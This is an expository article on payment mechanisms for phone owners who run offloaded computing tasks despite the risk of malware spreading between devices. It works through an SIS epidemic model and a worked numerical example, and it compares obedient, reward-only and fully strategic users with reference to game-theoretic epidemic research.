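# Incentive mechanisms for strategic users who share security risks

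## Shared security risk and the two kinds of user

Some services run on equipment that belongs to their users. A mobile network operator may pay phone owners to run computing tasks for other phones nearby. Taking part earns the owner a reward but exposes the phone to attack, and a compromised phone can infect others. An incentive mechanism for such a service is a rule for payments, taxes or subsidies. Its designer expects users to decide for themselves how much to take part or how well to protect their devices. The subject draws on game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on other people's choices, and on epidemic theory, the study of how infections spread through a population.

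In *Designing Security-Aware Incentives for Computation Offloading via Device-to-Device Communication*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016) modeled the phone case mathematically. Some companies offer related services. Acurast, for example, rewards phone owners who let developers run applications and data analysis on their phones.

### Phones that serve other phones

A phone often has more computing to do than its processor or battery can handle. It can send the work to the operator's servers at the base station, but those servers have limited capacity and the wireless network can become congested. In Xu and colleagues' model, the operator then passes the task to an idle phone within direct wireless range. The phone that sends out the task is the requester and the phone that runs it is the server, though any phone can take either role at different times.

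Serving tasks uses energy, so the operator compensates owners with money or free data. Each owner agrees to a *participation level* a, the number of tasks per unit of time the owner is willing to serve. Owners receive r per task, up to a cap. Contracts are short, and an owner can revise the level at any time.

The security risk comes from the task data, which arrive directly from another user's phone instead of through the operator's trusted base station. If the requester's phone is compromised, it infects the server's phone with probability β. Xu and colleagues assume that the server's phone cannot infect the requester's, because the returned result is small and the requester's phone can check it far more effectively. A compromised phone can no longer serve, and its owner bears a cost q per unit of time until it recovers. It can still send out tasks, and every phone that accepts one runs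 the same risk. Recovery takes 1/δ units of time on average and brings no immunity, a pattern epidemiologists call SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible).

Neither the operator nor the other owners can tell which phones are compromised, so the operator cannot shut them out. Xu and colleagues also assume that phones move about enough that any requester is equally likely to meet any server. The probability that a given task comes from a compromised phone then equals the *compromised fraction* θ, the share of all phones infected at that time. In their simulations, fast-moving phones behaved as the analysis predicted, but slow-moving phones, which keep meeting the same few neighbours, visibly departed from it.

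The following numbers serve as a running example. All owners are alike, and the cap on rewards is too high to matter. Owners do not discount the future, so they weigh a loss next year the same as an equal loss today.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v(x) | What a reward of x is worth to an owner | √x |
| r | Reward per task | 4 |
| c | Owner's cost per task | 0.5 |
| β | Chance of infection per task served for a compromised phone | 0.5 |
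| δ | Recovery rate | 1 |
| τ = β/δ | Effective infection rate | 0.5 |
| q | Owner's cost per unit of time while compromised | 1 |
| b | Operator's benefit per completed task | 8 |

The values are illustrative and make the arithmetic easy. The square root expresses diminishing returns, so four times the reward is worth only twice as much to the owner.

Suppose a quarter of all phones are compromised, and half the tasks sent from compromised phones infect the phone that serves them. An owner who serves four tasks per unit of time serves an average of one task from a compromised phone in that time. The owner can therefore expect two units of time in service before an infection, followed by one unit of recovery. If half of all phones were compromised, the expected time in service would fall to one unit, even though the owner had changed nothing.

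### A risk that other people help to set

An *interdependent security risk* is a risk of loss to one user that depends on other users' actions as well as that user's own. The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002) introduced the idea in *Interdependent Security* with the example of airlines deciding whether to screen checked baggage. An airline that screens every bag it accepts may still load an unscreened bag transferred from a competitor. Kunreuther and Heal cite the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, which someone had checked in on another airline. Similarly, a virus can spread from one computer to others on a shared network, and a fire can spread from one flat to the rest of the building. In the published version, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) describe the general case as protection against a risk "whose magnitude depends on the actions of others".

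An *externality* is an effect of one user's choice on others that the user neither pays for nor gets paid for. A phone owner who agrees to serve more tasks collects the extra reward and bears the extra chance of recovery costs, but does not bear the harm to other phones that theirs may infect. While an infection is circulating, this externality matters even in a very large population, where one owner cannot noticeably change the fraction of phones that are compromised. The harm that one owner adds is tiny for each of the others, but the total across all of them can be as large as any reward or cost the owner personally faces.

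Paid services that relay internet traffic are a real example. Google has warned consumers about apps that offer money for "unused bandwidth", because the outsiders whose traffic passes through the device can reach other private devices on the same home network. Krebs on Security (2026) described how this can harm someone who never agreed to it. A guest whose phone carries such an app joins the household Wi-Fi, and by the time the guest leaves, attackers have infected the host's digital photo frame and television box. Infection spreads differently in the phone model, where it travels with the tasks themselves. Gains and losses are divided in much the same way, except that many owners of relaying devices do not know that they are taking part.

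### Taking part and paying for protection

Users can put others at risk by doing more of a risky activity or by spending less on making it safe. The law and economics of accidents has long distinguished these as *level of activity* and *level of care*. For a driver, activity is how often they drive and care is how fast. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why the distinction matters. Suppose a driver makes z trips and spends x on care during each, and each trip has an expected harm to others of p(x)h, the probability of an accident times its cost. Each trip then costs society x + p(x)h. If the law makes drivers pay only when they were careless, a driver who takes proper care pays x per trip and nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so makes too many trips. If drivers must pay for every accident they cause, they face the full cost and choose both care and activity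 correctly.

The analogous mistake for an operator would be to insist on security software and then pay for each task as if no risk remained. But every phone owner is a potential victim as well as a potential source of infection. Shavell shows that when both sides choose how active to be, no liability rule based only on care leads to all the right choices. The right choices do follow if those who cause harm pay the state for it and victims bear their own losses. For phones, that would mean charging each owner for infections passed on, without compensating the owners who caught them. The operator cannot see who infected whom, so it would have to base the charge on something it can observe, such as the participation level.

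Xu and colleagues study only activity. Their owners choose a and take β and δ as given. The more recent *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) includes an example of the same choice, in which each person enjoys company, dislikes infection, and picks a high or low level of socialising. Kunreuther and Heal study only care. Their airline flies regardless and decides only whether to pay for screening. *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (2025) also studies only care, and in its model healthy people may pay a fixed cost to reduce their expected loss from infection.

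Users respond to one another differently in these settings. When other phone owners take on more tasks, the infection grows and each remaining owner has reason to take on fewer, which limits the danger. When other airlines leave their bags unscreened, screening one's own buys less safety, so each airline has less reason to screen, though getting some airlines to screen can lead the rest to follow. The incentive reverses when protection also blocks infection from others. The more people adopt it, the less each further person needs it, so users can free-ride on the effort of others. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) focuses on this problem. Protection can also harm other users. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), defending a target well reduces contagion but also diverts the attacker to somebody else. The phone model contains no attacker who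 picks targets, so this last effect does not arise there.

### Obeying, chasing the reward, weighing the risk

A *non-strategic* user takes a given action regardless of risk or reward, while a *strategic* user considers both and chooses the action that maximizes their own utility. To predict what strategic users will choose, the designer usually looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no user can gain by changing only their own. In the phone example, an equilibrium consists of a participation level for each owner and the fraction of compromised phones that those levels sustain, such that no owner would prefer a different level given that fraction.

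The operator first announces the reward r, and the owners then respond. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and the others react. The operator gains b − r on each task that a phone completes, which is 4 in the running example, and a compromised phone completes none. The operator's gain therefore depends on *effective participation*, the average participation that phones actually deliver, rather than the sum of what owners have promised. Xu and colleagues stress that the owners also react to each other through the infection, whereas followers in a conventional Stackelberg game react only to the leader. The analysis has to work backwards, from the equilibrium among owners at each possible reward to the reward that is best for the operator.

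A designer might assume any of three things about the people on the other side of the contract.

If users *obey*, each phone serves the number of tasks that the operator assigns, and participation doesn't change as infection rises or falls. The classic epidemic results make this assumption by treating the contact rate as a fixed property of the population.

*Users respond to the reward and ignore the infection.* Xu and colleagues call these users myopic. A myopic user weighs the value of the payment against the cost of the work and picks the best level of participation as though there were no attacks. This level is the *attack-free participation*, which in the square-root example equals r/(4c²), or 4 tasks per unit of time. It doubles if the operator doubles the reward, but does not change even if half the phones in the city are compromised.

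Users who respond to both are strategic in the full sense. They choose 4 tasks when there is no infection and fewer as the compromised fraction rises.

The comparison between strategic users and the fixed-action epidemic models rests on this distinction, and users who respond only to rewards are easy to misclassify. With the reward fixed, these users always serve 4 tasks, so an infection spreads among them as it would among obedient users assigned the same level. They behave differently from obedient users only when the operator changes the reward, and from fully strategic users only when there is an infection to react to. A designer who sees participation rise with pay therefore knows that users are not obedient, but not whether they will reduce their participation when phones start to fail.

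Strategic users are less unusual in epidemic models now than when Xu and colleagues presented theirs as a sharp departure from existing studies. According to the review *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025), game-theoretic models of epidemics began with voluntary vaccination and now cover distancing, mask wearing and responses to official recommendations. Some recent work also relaxes the assumption that people choose perfectly. *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin, 2026) models people who decide whether to follow distancing advice, and varies how reliably they pick the better option.

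An experiment by Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offers direct evidence on which assumption fits real users. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they offered people money to download an unknown program called a "Distributed Computing Client" and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but participants had no way to know that. The researchers raised the pay each week for five weeks. The share of people who ran the program after viewing the task was 22% at $0.01 and 43% at $1.00. For about half of the downloads, the program asked for administrator access, which triggered a security warning on newer versions of Windows, but the warning had no observable effect. In a survey afterwards, around 70% of respondents said they understood that running unknown programs was dangerous.

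These people were not obedient, and their indifference to the warning resembles that of the reward-only user. Another result suggests users who weigh the risk. Participants who joined for $0.50 or $1.00 rated the danger higher than those who joined for ten cents or less, at 2.92 against 2.43 on a five-point scale. Christin and colleagues conclude that people who "should have known better" gave in once the money was good enough. But a user who weighs the risk and finds it small would also refuse low pay and accept higher pay. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the survey covered only people who had completed the task, and the pay changed from week to week while the danger did not.

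## Infection when users follow fixed actions

When users are obedient, the operator sets the participation level a, and only the infection changes over time.

Epidemiologists had models of how infection spreads when behavior is fixed long before phones ran computing tasks for each other. Prakash et al. name Kephart and White among the first to apply such models to computer viruses. The most widely studied models are "homogeneous", meaning every individual has equal contact with all the others.

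### The SIS equation and its threshold

Two flows change the compromised fraction θ. Compromised phones recover at rate δ, which removes δθ per unit of time. Meanwhile the healthy phones, a fraction 1 − θ of the total, each serve a tasks. A fraction θ of those tasks come from compromised phones, and each of these infects the server with probability β. New infections therefore arrive at rate (1 − θ) × a × θ × β. Subtracting recoveries from infections gives

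dθ/dt = θ[(1 − θ)βa − δ].

The infection term contains θ twice, with opposite effects. When more phones are compromised, more tasks are dangerous, but fewer healthy phones remain that can be infected.

When almost every phone is healthy, the bracket is close to βa − δ, so a small outbreak grows only if βa > δ, or equivalently τ > 1/a. The value 1/a is the *critical infection rate*. The product τa is the average number of phones that one compromised phone infects before it recovers, when all the others are healthy. Epidemiologists call it the basic reproduction number, R₀.

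If τa is at most 1, the bracket is negative for every positive θ, and the infection dies out from any starting point. If τa is greater than 1, the bracket is positive while θ is small and turns negative once θ passes 1 − 1/(τa). The compromised fraction rises towards that value from below and falls towards it from above, so it settles at

θ = 1 − 1/(τa).

This is Proposition 3 of Xu and colleagues. They also say that the infection always dies out if β is smaller than δ, but this is true only when a is at most 1. A phone that serves many tasks gives the infection many chances to spread, and in one of their simulations the infection persists with β = 0.4 and δ = 1.

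In the running example, τ = 0.5 and a = 4, so τa = 2 and half of all phones end up compromised. *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models* (Clancy and Tjia, 2017) gives the equation's exact solution over time. If 1% of phones start out compromised, the share reaches 25% after 3.9 units of time and 45% after 6.1, where one unit is the average recovery time.

A one-off clean-up would achieve little. If the operator repaired enough phones to cut the infected share from 50% to 5%, it would be back at 45% after 4.4 time units. A lasting improvement needs a change in β, δ or a.

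### The cap on effective participation

While an infection persists at a steady level, the bracket in the equation must equal zero. Then (1 − θ)βa = δ, and dividing by β gives

(1 − θ)a = 1/τ.

The left side is effective participation, and the right side does not contain *a*. Once the infection persists, a higher participation level does not increase the work done.

An infection stays steady only if each compromised phone infects, on average, exactly one other before it recovers. A compromised phone sends out as many tasks as any other, so healthy phones serve (1 − θ)a of its tasks per unit of time. Each task passes on the infection with probability β, and the phone stays compromised for 1/δ units of time on average. It therefore causes (1 − θ)a × β/δ infections, which equals 1 only when effective participation is 1/τ. If effective participation were higher, the infection would grow and put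 more phones out of service until effective participation fell back to 1/τ.

Below the threshold no phones stay compromised, and effective participation is simply a. In the long run it is therefore a or 1/τ, whichever is smaller. With τ = 0.5, the cap is 2 tasks per unit of time:

| Assigned level a | Phones compromised | Effective participation | Average time in service before infection |
|---|---|---|---|
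| 1 | 0% | 1 | no infection |
| 2 | 0% | 2 | no infection |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 75% | 2 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 87.5% | 2 | 1/7 |

Doubling a from 4 to 8 takes another quarter of the phones out of service, and the rest each do twice as much work to deliver the same 2 tasks. The operator would get the same output at a = 2 with every phone healthy, which matters when setting the reward.

The owners are much worse off at the higher levels. At a = 2, an owner's reward is worth √8 and the work costs 1, a gain of about 1.83 per unit of time. At a = 8, the owner gains about 1.66 while in service, but is in service only a quarter of the time and bears the recovery cost of 1 for the rest. The owner therefore loses about 0.34 on average and would do better to serve no tasks, but an obedient owner keeps serving them at this level.

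### Users with different participation levels

Real users would not all have the same level. Suppose that a share w₁ of phones serve a₁ tasks, a share w₂ serve a₂, and so on, and let θₖ be the compromised fraction within type k. Every type meets compromised requesters at the same overall rate θ, so infections and recoveries within type k balance when (1 − θₖ)βθaₖ = δθₖ. Solving for θₖ gives

θₖ = τθaₖ / (1 + τθaₖ).

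Phones that serve more tasks spend more of their time compromised. Averaging the balance condition over all types, with the shares as weights, and dividing by θ gives the same cap as before:

Σ wₖ(1 − θₖ)aₖ = 1/τ.

Substituting the formula for θₖ into the cap gives an equation for θ, Σ τwₖaₖ / (1 + τθaₖ) = 1. The left side falls steadily as θ rises and is below 1 at θ = 1, so the equation has exactly one positive solution if the left side is above 1 at θ = 0, and none otherwise. At θ = 0 the left side equals τ times the average participation level, so the critical infection rate is 1 divided by that average (Proposition 6 of Xu and colleagues).

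Only the average matters for the threshold because a phone that serves many tasks is more likely to catch the infection but no more likely to pass it on. Phones spread the infection through the tasks they send, and the model assumes that all types send equally many. If the phones that serve the most tasks also sent the most, the infection could persist at a lower τ.

Xu and colleagues tested the result by simulating 100 phones moving around a square area. Of these, 30% served 3 tasks per unit of time and 70% served 5, regardless of the risk. The average is 4.4, so the predicted critical rate is 1/4.4, or 0.227. With τ = 0.2, the infection died out. With τ = 0.4, it persisted, and the share of compromised phones fluctuated around 42%.

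The formula also predicts that 42% of phones are infected at τ = 0.4, including about 34% of the less active phones and 46% of the more active ones. The less active phones deliver 2.0 tasks each and the more active ones 2.7. Users of the more active phones therefore promise two thirds more work, but their phones deliver only about a third more. Effective participation across both groups is 2.5, which equals 1/τ.

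### Assumptions about the infection itself

Besides fixed user actions, the equation relies on random mixing, a very large population and constant rates. These assumptions would matter just as much if users were strategic.

Under *random mixing*, any phone is equally likely to serve any other. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) examines the opposite case, in which each individual keeps the same few neighbours. When each individual has three neighbours, the random-mixing formula gives a critical rate of 1/3, but the rate in simulations was about 0.545. A newly infected individual probably has infected neighbours, because one of them was the source, so many of its contacts are with individuals who already have the infection.

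This is probably why slow-moving phones did not match the predictions of Xu and colleagues. If phones keep meeting the same neighbours, 1/a underestimates the critical rate. The cap of 1/τ would also be too strict, because healthy phones would meet compromised requesters less often than θ implies and could deliver more work before the infection caught up.

The equation can ignore chance when it describes a *very large population*. In a finite population, every infection of this kind eventually dies out, because at some point all the compromised phones happen to recover before infecting any others. For 100 phones in the running example, a formula in Clancy and Tjia gives a wait of about 120 million recovery times, which is over 300,000 years if recovery takes a day. For 20 phones, their exact formula gives just under 70 recovery times. An operator can safely treat an infection across a city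 as permanent, but in a small office it may die out by chance within months.

*Constant rates* mean that β and δ stay the same however far the infection has spread. Recovery might well slow down, though, if thousands of owners needed help at once. Effective participation at a steady level of infection would still equal δ/β, but δ would fall as more phones were compromised. Assigning more tasks would then reduce the work done instead of leaving it unchanged.

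The assumption also simplifies the choice of policy. Park, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Time-optimal vaccination in state-dependent SIR models*, studied how to bring an infection below a set level as fast as possible when recovery brings immunity. With constant rates, the fastest policy switches at most once, from no vaccination to vaccination at full capacity, so the planner only has to find the best moment to start. Park and colleagues proved that this rule still holds for some kinds of varying rates. For others, they used computations to find a faster policy in which vaccination starts, pauses and resumes.

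The derivation of the cap does not depend on obedience, which is a separate assumption about a. If the other assumptions hold and the infection stays at a steady positive level, effective participation is 1/τ, whether the operator assigned the participation levels or the owners chose them.

### Designing for people who comply

A designer who assumes users will obey can set their participation directly or impose restrictions. For the phones in the running example, the best assignment is a = 1/τ = 2, which delivers as much work as any higher level and lets the infection die out. To find it, the operator needs to know only β and δ, not what owners think of the reward, the work or the risk.

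Much of the research on epidemic control takes the same approach. In *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, Liu and Dayanıklı (2026) observe that the standard models assume that a central planner chooses the strength of each measure and everyone complies. In one of their examples, *Optimality of vaccination for an SIR epidemic with an ICU constraint* by Della Rossa, Freddi and Goreac (2024), the planner sets the vaccination rate directly to limit costs while keeping infections within intensive care capacity. The best policy is to vaccinate at the maximum rate from the start and later stop.

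Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025), in *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, show how much the assumption simplifies. Their planner sets an activity level a for the whole population, where 1 is normal life. Transmission is proportional to a², because a contact needs two people and both have cut back. (In the phone model, participation affects only the serving side, so a appears once.) Testing, tracing and isolating cases multiplies transmission by a further factor α. To suppress the disease until a vaccine arrives, the planner holds the number of new infections per case at 1, so αa²R₀ = 1 and

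a = 1/√(αR₀).

The policy is a single number, the activity level a. Plank and colleagues used New Zealand's response to Covid-19 to estimate the daily cost per person as 46(1 − a) + 36(1 − a)² New Zealand dollars. With α = 0.8 and R₀ = 1.5, people must reduce their activity by about 9%, which costs each person $4 a day. With R₀ = 3, the reduction is 35% and the cost is about $21 a day. Multiplying the daily cost by the number of days until the vaccine gives the cost of the whole strategy.

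But a successful suppression policy removes each person's own reason to follow it. The formula leaves out the cost of infections because suppression keeps them rare. With R₀ = 3, someone who returned to normal life would save about $21 a day at almost no risk to themselves, but if many people did so, the disease would spread again. Plank and colleagues do not model people abandoning suppression, though they warn that eliminating a disease requires high compliance over a long period.

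In the model of a milder strategy, which slows the epidemic without stopping it, self-interested people generally reduced their activity by less than the planner would have chosen, and the total cost was higher. In one scenario, with a highly transmissible but mild disease, neither the planner nor the public reduced activity at all.

Models that do not assume perfect compliance lose much of this simplicity. In *Optimal Control of an SIR Model with Noncompliance as a Social Contagion*, Ngo, Parkinson and Wang (2025) divide the population into people who follow the measures and people who do not. Their policy-maker chooses how much to spend on prevention, treatment and persuading people to comply, and they find the best combinations numerically.

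In the model of Liu and Dayanıklı, the government issues guidelines and people choose how far to follow them. To plan ahead, the government must track seven quantities: the shares of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, the future costs that each of these groups expects, and its own remaining budget. Liu and Dayanıklı's proof that their equations have a unique solution covers only sufficiently short periods.

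In the classic epidemic model with full compliance, the least costly way to keep infections under a set limit is a policy called "filling the box", which at each moment imposes the weakest restrictions that will keep them there. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) applies a similar policy to a population whose behaviour responds to the epidemic. The policy still keeps infections under the limit, but whether it is still the least costly is an open problem.

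## How a strategic user chooses a participation level

A strategic owner is paid for each task but may later suffer losses from an infection. To predict the owner's choice, Xu and colleagues combine the payments and losses in a single utility function.

### Pay and work without attacks

An owner who serves a tasks per unit of time receives a reward of ra, which is worth v(ra) to them, and bears a cost of ca. Utility per unit of time is therefore

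u(a) = v(ra) − ca.

Each additional task adds less value than the one before but costs the same, so u rises to a peak and then falls. The attack-free participation is the level at this peak, where the value of the reward for a little more work equals the cost of that work: r·v′(ra) = c. For v(x) = √x, this condition becomes √r/(2√a) = c, which gives a = r/(4c²). In the running example, u(a) = 2√a − 0.5a, and the owner's utility is highest at 4 tasks, where it equals 2. If each task cost 1 instead of 0.5, the best level would be 1 task.

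Xu and colleagues assume that attack-free participation always rises with the reward, but diminishing returns alone do not guarantee this. For example, if v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), further earnings soon add little value for the owner. With c = 0.5, raising the reward from 2 to 4 then lowers participation from 0.69 to 0.52, because the owner can earn enough with less work.

### What an infection costs the owner

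When a fraction θ of tasks comes from compromised phones, infections reach the owner's phone at rate βθa. After each infection, the owner stops earning u(a) and bears a cost q per unit of time until the phone recovers.

Owners may also care less about later events. The model weights utility t units of time ahead by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. All times count equally when ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 utility one unit of time ahead counts for 37% as much as utility today. Xu and colleagues scale the total so that a constant utility of u forever has a value of u.

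Let U be the value, on that scale, of having a phone in service. An infection replaces U with −q for the length of the recovery, so it costs the owner U + q per unit of time. Discounting reduces the effective length of the recovery from 1/δ to 1/(ρ + δ). The loss from one infection is then (U + q)/(ρ + δ), and

U = u(a) − βθa × (U + q)/(ρ + δ).

Solving for U gives the *foresighted utility*:

U = [(ρ + δ)u(a) − βθaq] / (ρ + δ + βθa).

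When ρ = 0, the phone spends a fraction δ/(δ + βθa) of its time in service, earning u(a), and the remaining βθa/(δ + βθa) compromised, losing q. U is its average payoff over time. A positive ρ puts more weight on the time in service, because the phone starts in service. As ρ grows without limit, U approaches u(a).

### The best level

Setting the derivative of U with respect to a equal to zero gives the condition for the best level:

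u′(a)(ρ + δ + βθa) − βθ(u(a) + q) = 0.

An equivalent form is u′(a) = βθ × (U + q)/(ρ + δ). The left side is the net gain from one more task. The right side is the chance that the task infects the phone, multiplied by the loss from an infection.

Suppose half of all phones are compromised in the running example, so one more task has a 0.25 chance of causing an infection. An owner who serves 1 task has an average utility of 1, and an infected owner loses that utility plus 1 in recovery costs. The expected loss from an extra task is therefore 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The net gain from an extra task at that level is u′(1) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the expected loss, so the owner's best level is 1 task.

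| Phones compromised | Best level | Average utility at the best level | Average utility at 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.63 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0 |

Most of the reduction comes early, partly because an owner has less to lose from an infection as θ rises. The loss is about 3 when almost all phones are healthy, 2 when half are compromised and 1.73 when all are.

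Proposition 1 of Xu and colleagues establishes the general pattern. The left side of the condition for the best level falls steadily as a rises, so at most one level can satisfy it. At the attack-free level u′(a) is zero and the left side is negative whenever θ is positive, so any infection at all pushes the best level below attack-free participation. To see the effect of a growing infection, rewrite the condition as

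(u(a) + q)/u′(a) − a = (ρ + δ)/(βθ).

The left side rises with the participation level a, and the right side falls as the compromised fraction θ rises, so a higher θ always means a lower best level.

Infection also makes pay less effective. Raising the reward from 4 to 8 doubles the best participation level when there are no attacks, but raises it only from 1 to 1.45 when half the phones are compromised. A better-paid owner also loses more income when the phone is out of service.

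### When an owner stops taking part

Proposition 1 also gives a threshold. An owner who serves no tasks has no income to lose, so a first infection would cost only q/(ρ + δ). If the expected loss from the first bit of work is at least its net gain, the owner serves nothing. This happens when

θ ≥ (r·v′(0) − c)(ρ + δ)/(qβ).

With v(x) = √x, the threshold is infinite because a small enough amount of pay is worth arbitrarily more than the work it requires. Owners in the running example therefore never quit. Xu and colleagues attribute participation at θ = 1 to β being below 1, but the owner in the running example would still serve 0.25 tasks if β were 1.

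Suppose instead that v(x) = ln(1 + x), so that v′(0) = 1, and that the recovery cost q rises to 14. The net gain from the first bit of work is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per task. When half the phones are compromised, each task has a 0.25 chance of a loss of 14, so the expected loss is also 3.5 and the threshold is θ = 0.5. This owner serves 1.75 tasks when no phones are compromised, 0.57 when a tenth are, 0.19 when a quarter are, and none when half or more are. With q = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 7, which θ cannot reach because it is at most 1.

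Owners with high recovery costs or low valuations of the reward drop out first. They return at the same θ at which they left, because other owners' actions affect their decision only through θ. The two points can differ when the danger also depends on other people's activity. Dasaratha (2020), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, simulated an epidemic in which half the population faced a high cost of infection. Those people stopped all activity once the disease was widespread enough, and resumed it only after prevalence had fallen below the level at which they had stopped.

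### Recovery speed, infection chance and foresight

The rewritten condition has a, u and q on one side and everything else on the other, in the single ratio (ρ + δ)/(βθ). It follows that the best level rises with faster recovery and heavier discounting, and falls with a higher chance of infection (Proposition 2). In the running example with half the phones compromised, doubling δ, halving β or raising ρ from 0 to 1 each raises the owner's best level from 1 to 1.63.

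A security improvement therefore reduces infection by less than it would if behavior stayed fixed. Halving β would halve the owner's infection rate, from 0.25 to 0.125, if the owner kept serving 1 task. Because the owner takes on more work, the rate falls only to 0.20. Economists call this response risk compensation, and it can even outweigh the improvement. If every phone were compromised, cutting β from 1 to 0.5 would raise the owner's infection rate slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27. Dasaratha found that such reversals require a severe disease and high prevalence. In a calibration based on Covid-19, they occurred with a basic reproduction number of 7 but not with 2.5.

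Slow recovery can make people more cautious. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (Buckley and Vladimirsky, 2025) compares people who ignore an epidemic with people who plan for it. Among those who ignored it, longer infections always led to a higher epidemic peak. Among the planners, the peak rose as the average infection lengthened from 2 to 10 days, then fell significantly as infections became even longer.

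The discount rate affects an owner's choice only relative to the recovery rate. With half the phones compromised, the best level is 1 at ρ = 0, 1.63 at ρ = 1 and 3.09 at ρ = 9. If recovery takes a day, an owner with ρ = 9 gives tomorrow about 0.01% of the weight of today, which is far more impatient than people ordinarily are. *Asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior* (Espinoza, Marathe and colleagues, 2021) uses a discount rate of 5% a year, which would leave the phone owner's choice practically the same as with no discounting. Owners who behave as if infection did not matter are therefore more likely to have not thought about it, or to not believe in it, than to be that impatient.

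The myopic user is the extreme case, in which ρ is infinite. This user stays at 4 tasks and, as the last column of the table shows, gets half the achievable utility when half the phones are compromised and none when every phone is. Some of the literature uses "myopic" in a milder sense. Dasaratha's myopic people count the full cost of an infection as soon as they catch it, so they become more careful as the disease spreads. They ignore only how their future risk and activity will change. In *Behavioral epidemiology* (2022), setting the weight of the future to zero made people distance less. The government in that model responded with a stricter lockdown, but infections and deaths were still higher.

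More foresight makes phone owners more cautious because their phones can be infected repeatedly. Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023), in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, instead study a disease that each person can catch only once. If people expect current conditions to last forever, caution only postpones an inevitable infection, so someone who did not discount the future would have no reason to be careful. A phone owner who serves fewer tasks, however, has fewer infections over the years, so caution is worthwhile even without discounting (ρ = 0).

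### Expecting the infection to stay as it is

The formula for U assumes that the owner expects the present θ to last, and so expects to choose the same level again after each recovery. Xu and colleagues call this bounded rationality. The assumption affects the predicted path towards the long run but not the long-run predictions themselves, because the owner's expectation is correct once the infection has settled.

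*Adaptive human behavior in epidemiological models* (Fenichel, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues, 2011) models contact with other people as a similar trade-off between benefit and infection risk. Its users also plan from a snapshot of the epidemic and revise their plans as the epidemic changes. Buckley and Vladimirsky call this "stroboscopic" planning, in contrast to models whose users foresee the whole course of the epidemic. Nemati Fard and colleagues defend using a snapshot because people rarely know the rates they would need for a forecast, and because errors about the distant future matter little if people discount it heavily. In their model, utility a month away has 4% of its present weight.

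The running example has no discounting, but the error from expecting θ to stay constant is still limited. The chance that a task infects the phone today depends only on today's θ. The future affects only the loss from an infection, which lies between 1.73 and 3. With half the phones compromised, an owner who knew all future values of θ would choose between 0.64 and 1.15 tasks, compared with 1 for an owner who expects no change. The lower figure applies when the infection is about to vanish, because time in service is about to become more valuable and the loss from an infection is therefore larger.

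In Buckley and Vladimirsky's simulations, everyone expects an effective cure on a known date, and people increase their contacts shortly before it because anyone infected then will not stay ill for long. *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* (2025) calls this "reverse anticipation". *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty* (Doebeli and Vladimirsky, 2026) instead assumes that a vaccine arrives and that people who are already infected still recover at the usual rate. For the phone operator, a tool that repairs compromised phones is like the cure, and a patch that protects only healthy phones is like the vaccine. Announcing the repair tool in advance would encourage owners to take more risks until it arrived, while announcing the patch would encourage them to take fewer.

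In other settings, relying on a snapshot is more of a problem when people plan further ahead. In *Adaptive human behavior in epidemics* (2021), a preprint of their later article, Espinoza, Marathe and colleagues varied the number of days over which people planned while believing that prevalence would stay constant. The epidemic was smallest with a horizon of 20 to 25 days. With longer horizons, they suggest, the belief in constant prevalence distorted people's assessment of the risk.

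### Ignoring the effect on others

The owner in the model treats θ as given because one phone among very many cannot change it. Doebeli and Vladimirsky make the same assumption about one person in an epidemic. The assumption would be wrong in an office with 20 phones, where an owner who caught the infection would noticeably raise the risk they faced after recovering. Owners there would have a selfish reason to be somewhat more careful than the formula implies.

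A separate assumption is that owners care only about their own payoff. Even in a city, where one phone barely changes θ, that phone can infect others. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021) calls this a dynamic externality, since today's choices affect the infection that everyone faces later. When an infection is steady, each compromised phone infects one other on average before it recovers. An owner who cared about that next owner as much as about themselves would count roughly twice the loss, and more if they also considered later infections. With half the phones compromised, doubling the loss from 2 to 4 would lower the best participation level from 1 task to 0.44. Attack-free participation would stay at 4 tasks, because there would be no infection to pass on.

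### Knowing the risk

Owners also need to know θ, β and δ. They can probably learn from experience how long a recovery takes, but nobody can see which phones are compromised. Propositions 1 and 2 still describe an owner with mistaken beliefs, provided that θ, β and δ stand for what the owner believes. Predictions about the actual infection need the beliefs to be right. (People may also distort probabilities that they do know, which changes how much protection they choose in *Game-Theoretic Choice of Curing Rates Against Networked SIS Epidemics by Human Decision-Makers* (2018).)

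Espinoza and colleagues simulated people who respond only to visible symptoms. When 30% of infections were asymptomatic, people cut their contacts to as little as 50% of normal, but when 60% were asymptomatic, they cut their contacts only to 80%. Asymptomatic cases were less infectious than symptomatic ones, so a larger asymptomatic share always made the epidemic smaller if behavior was fixed, but it could make the epidemic bigger when people responded to symptoms, if asymptomatic cases were infectious enough.

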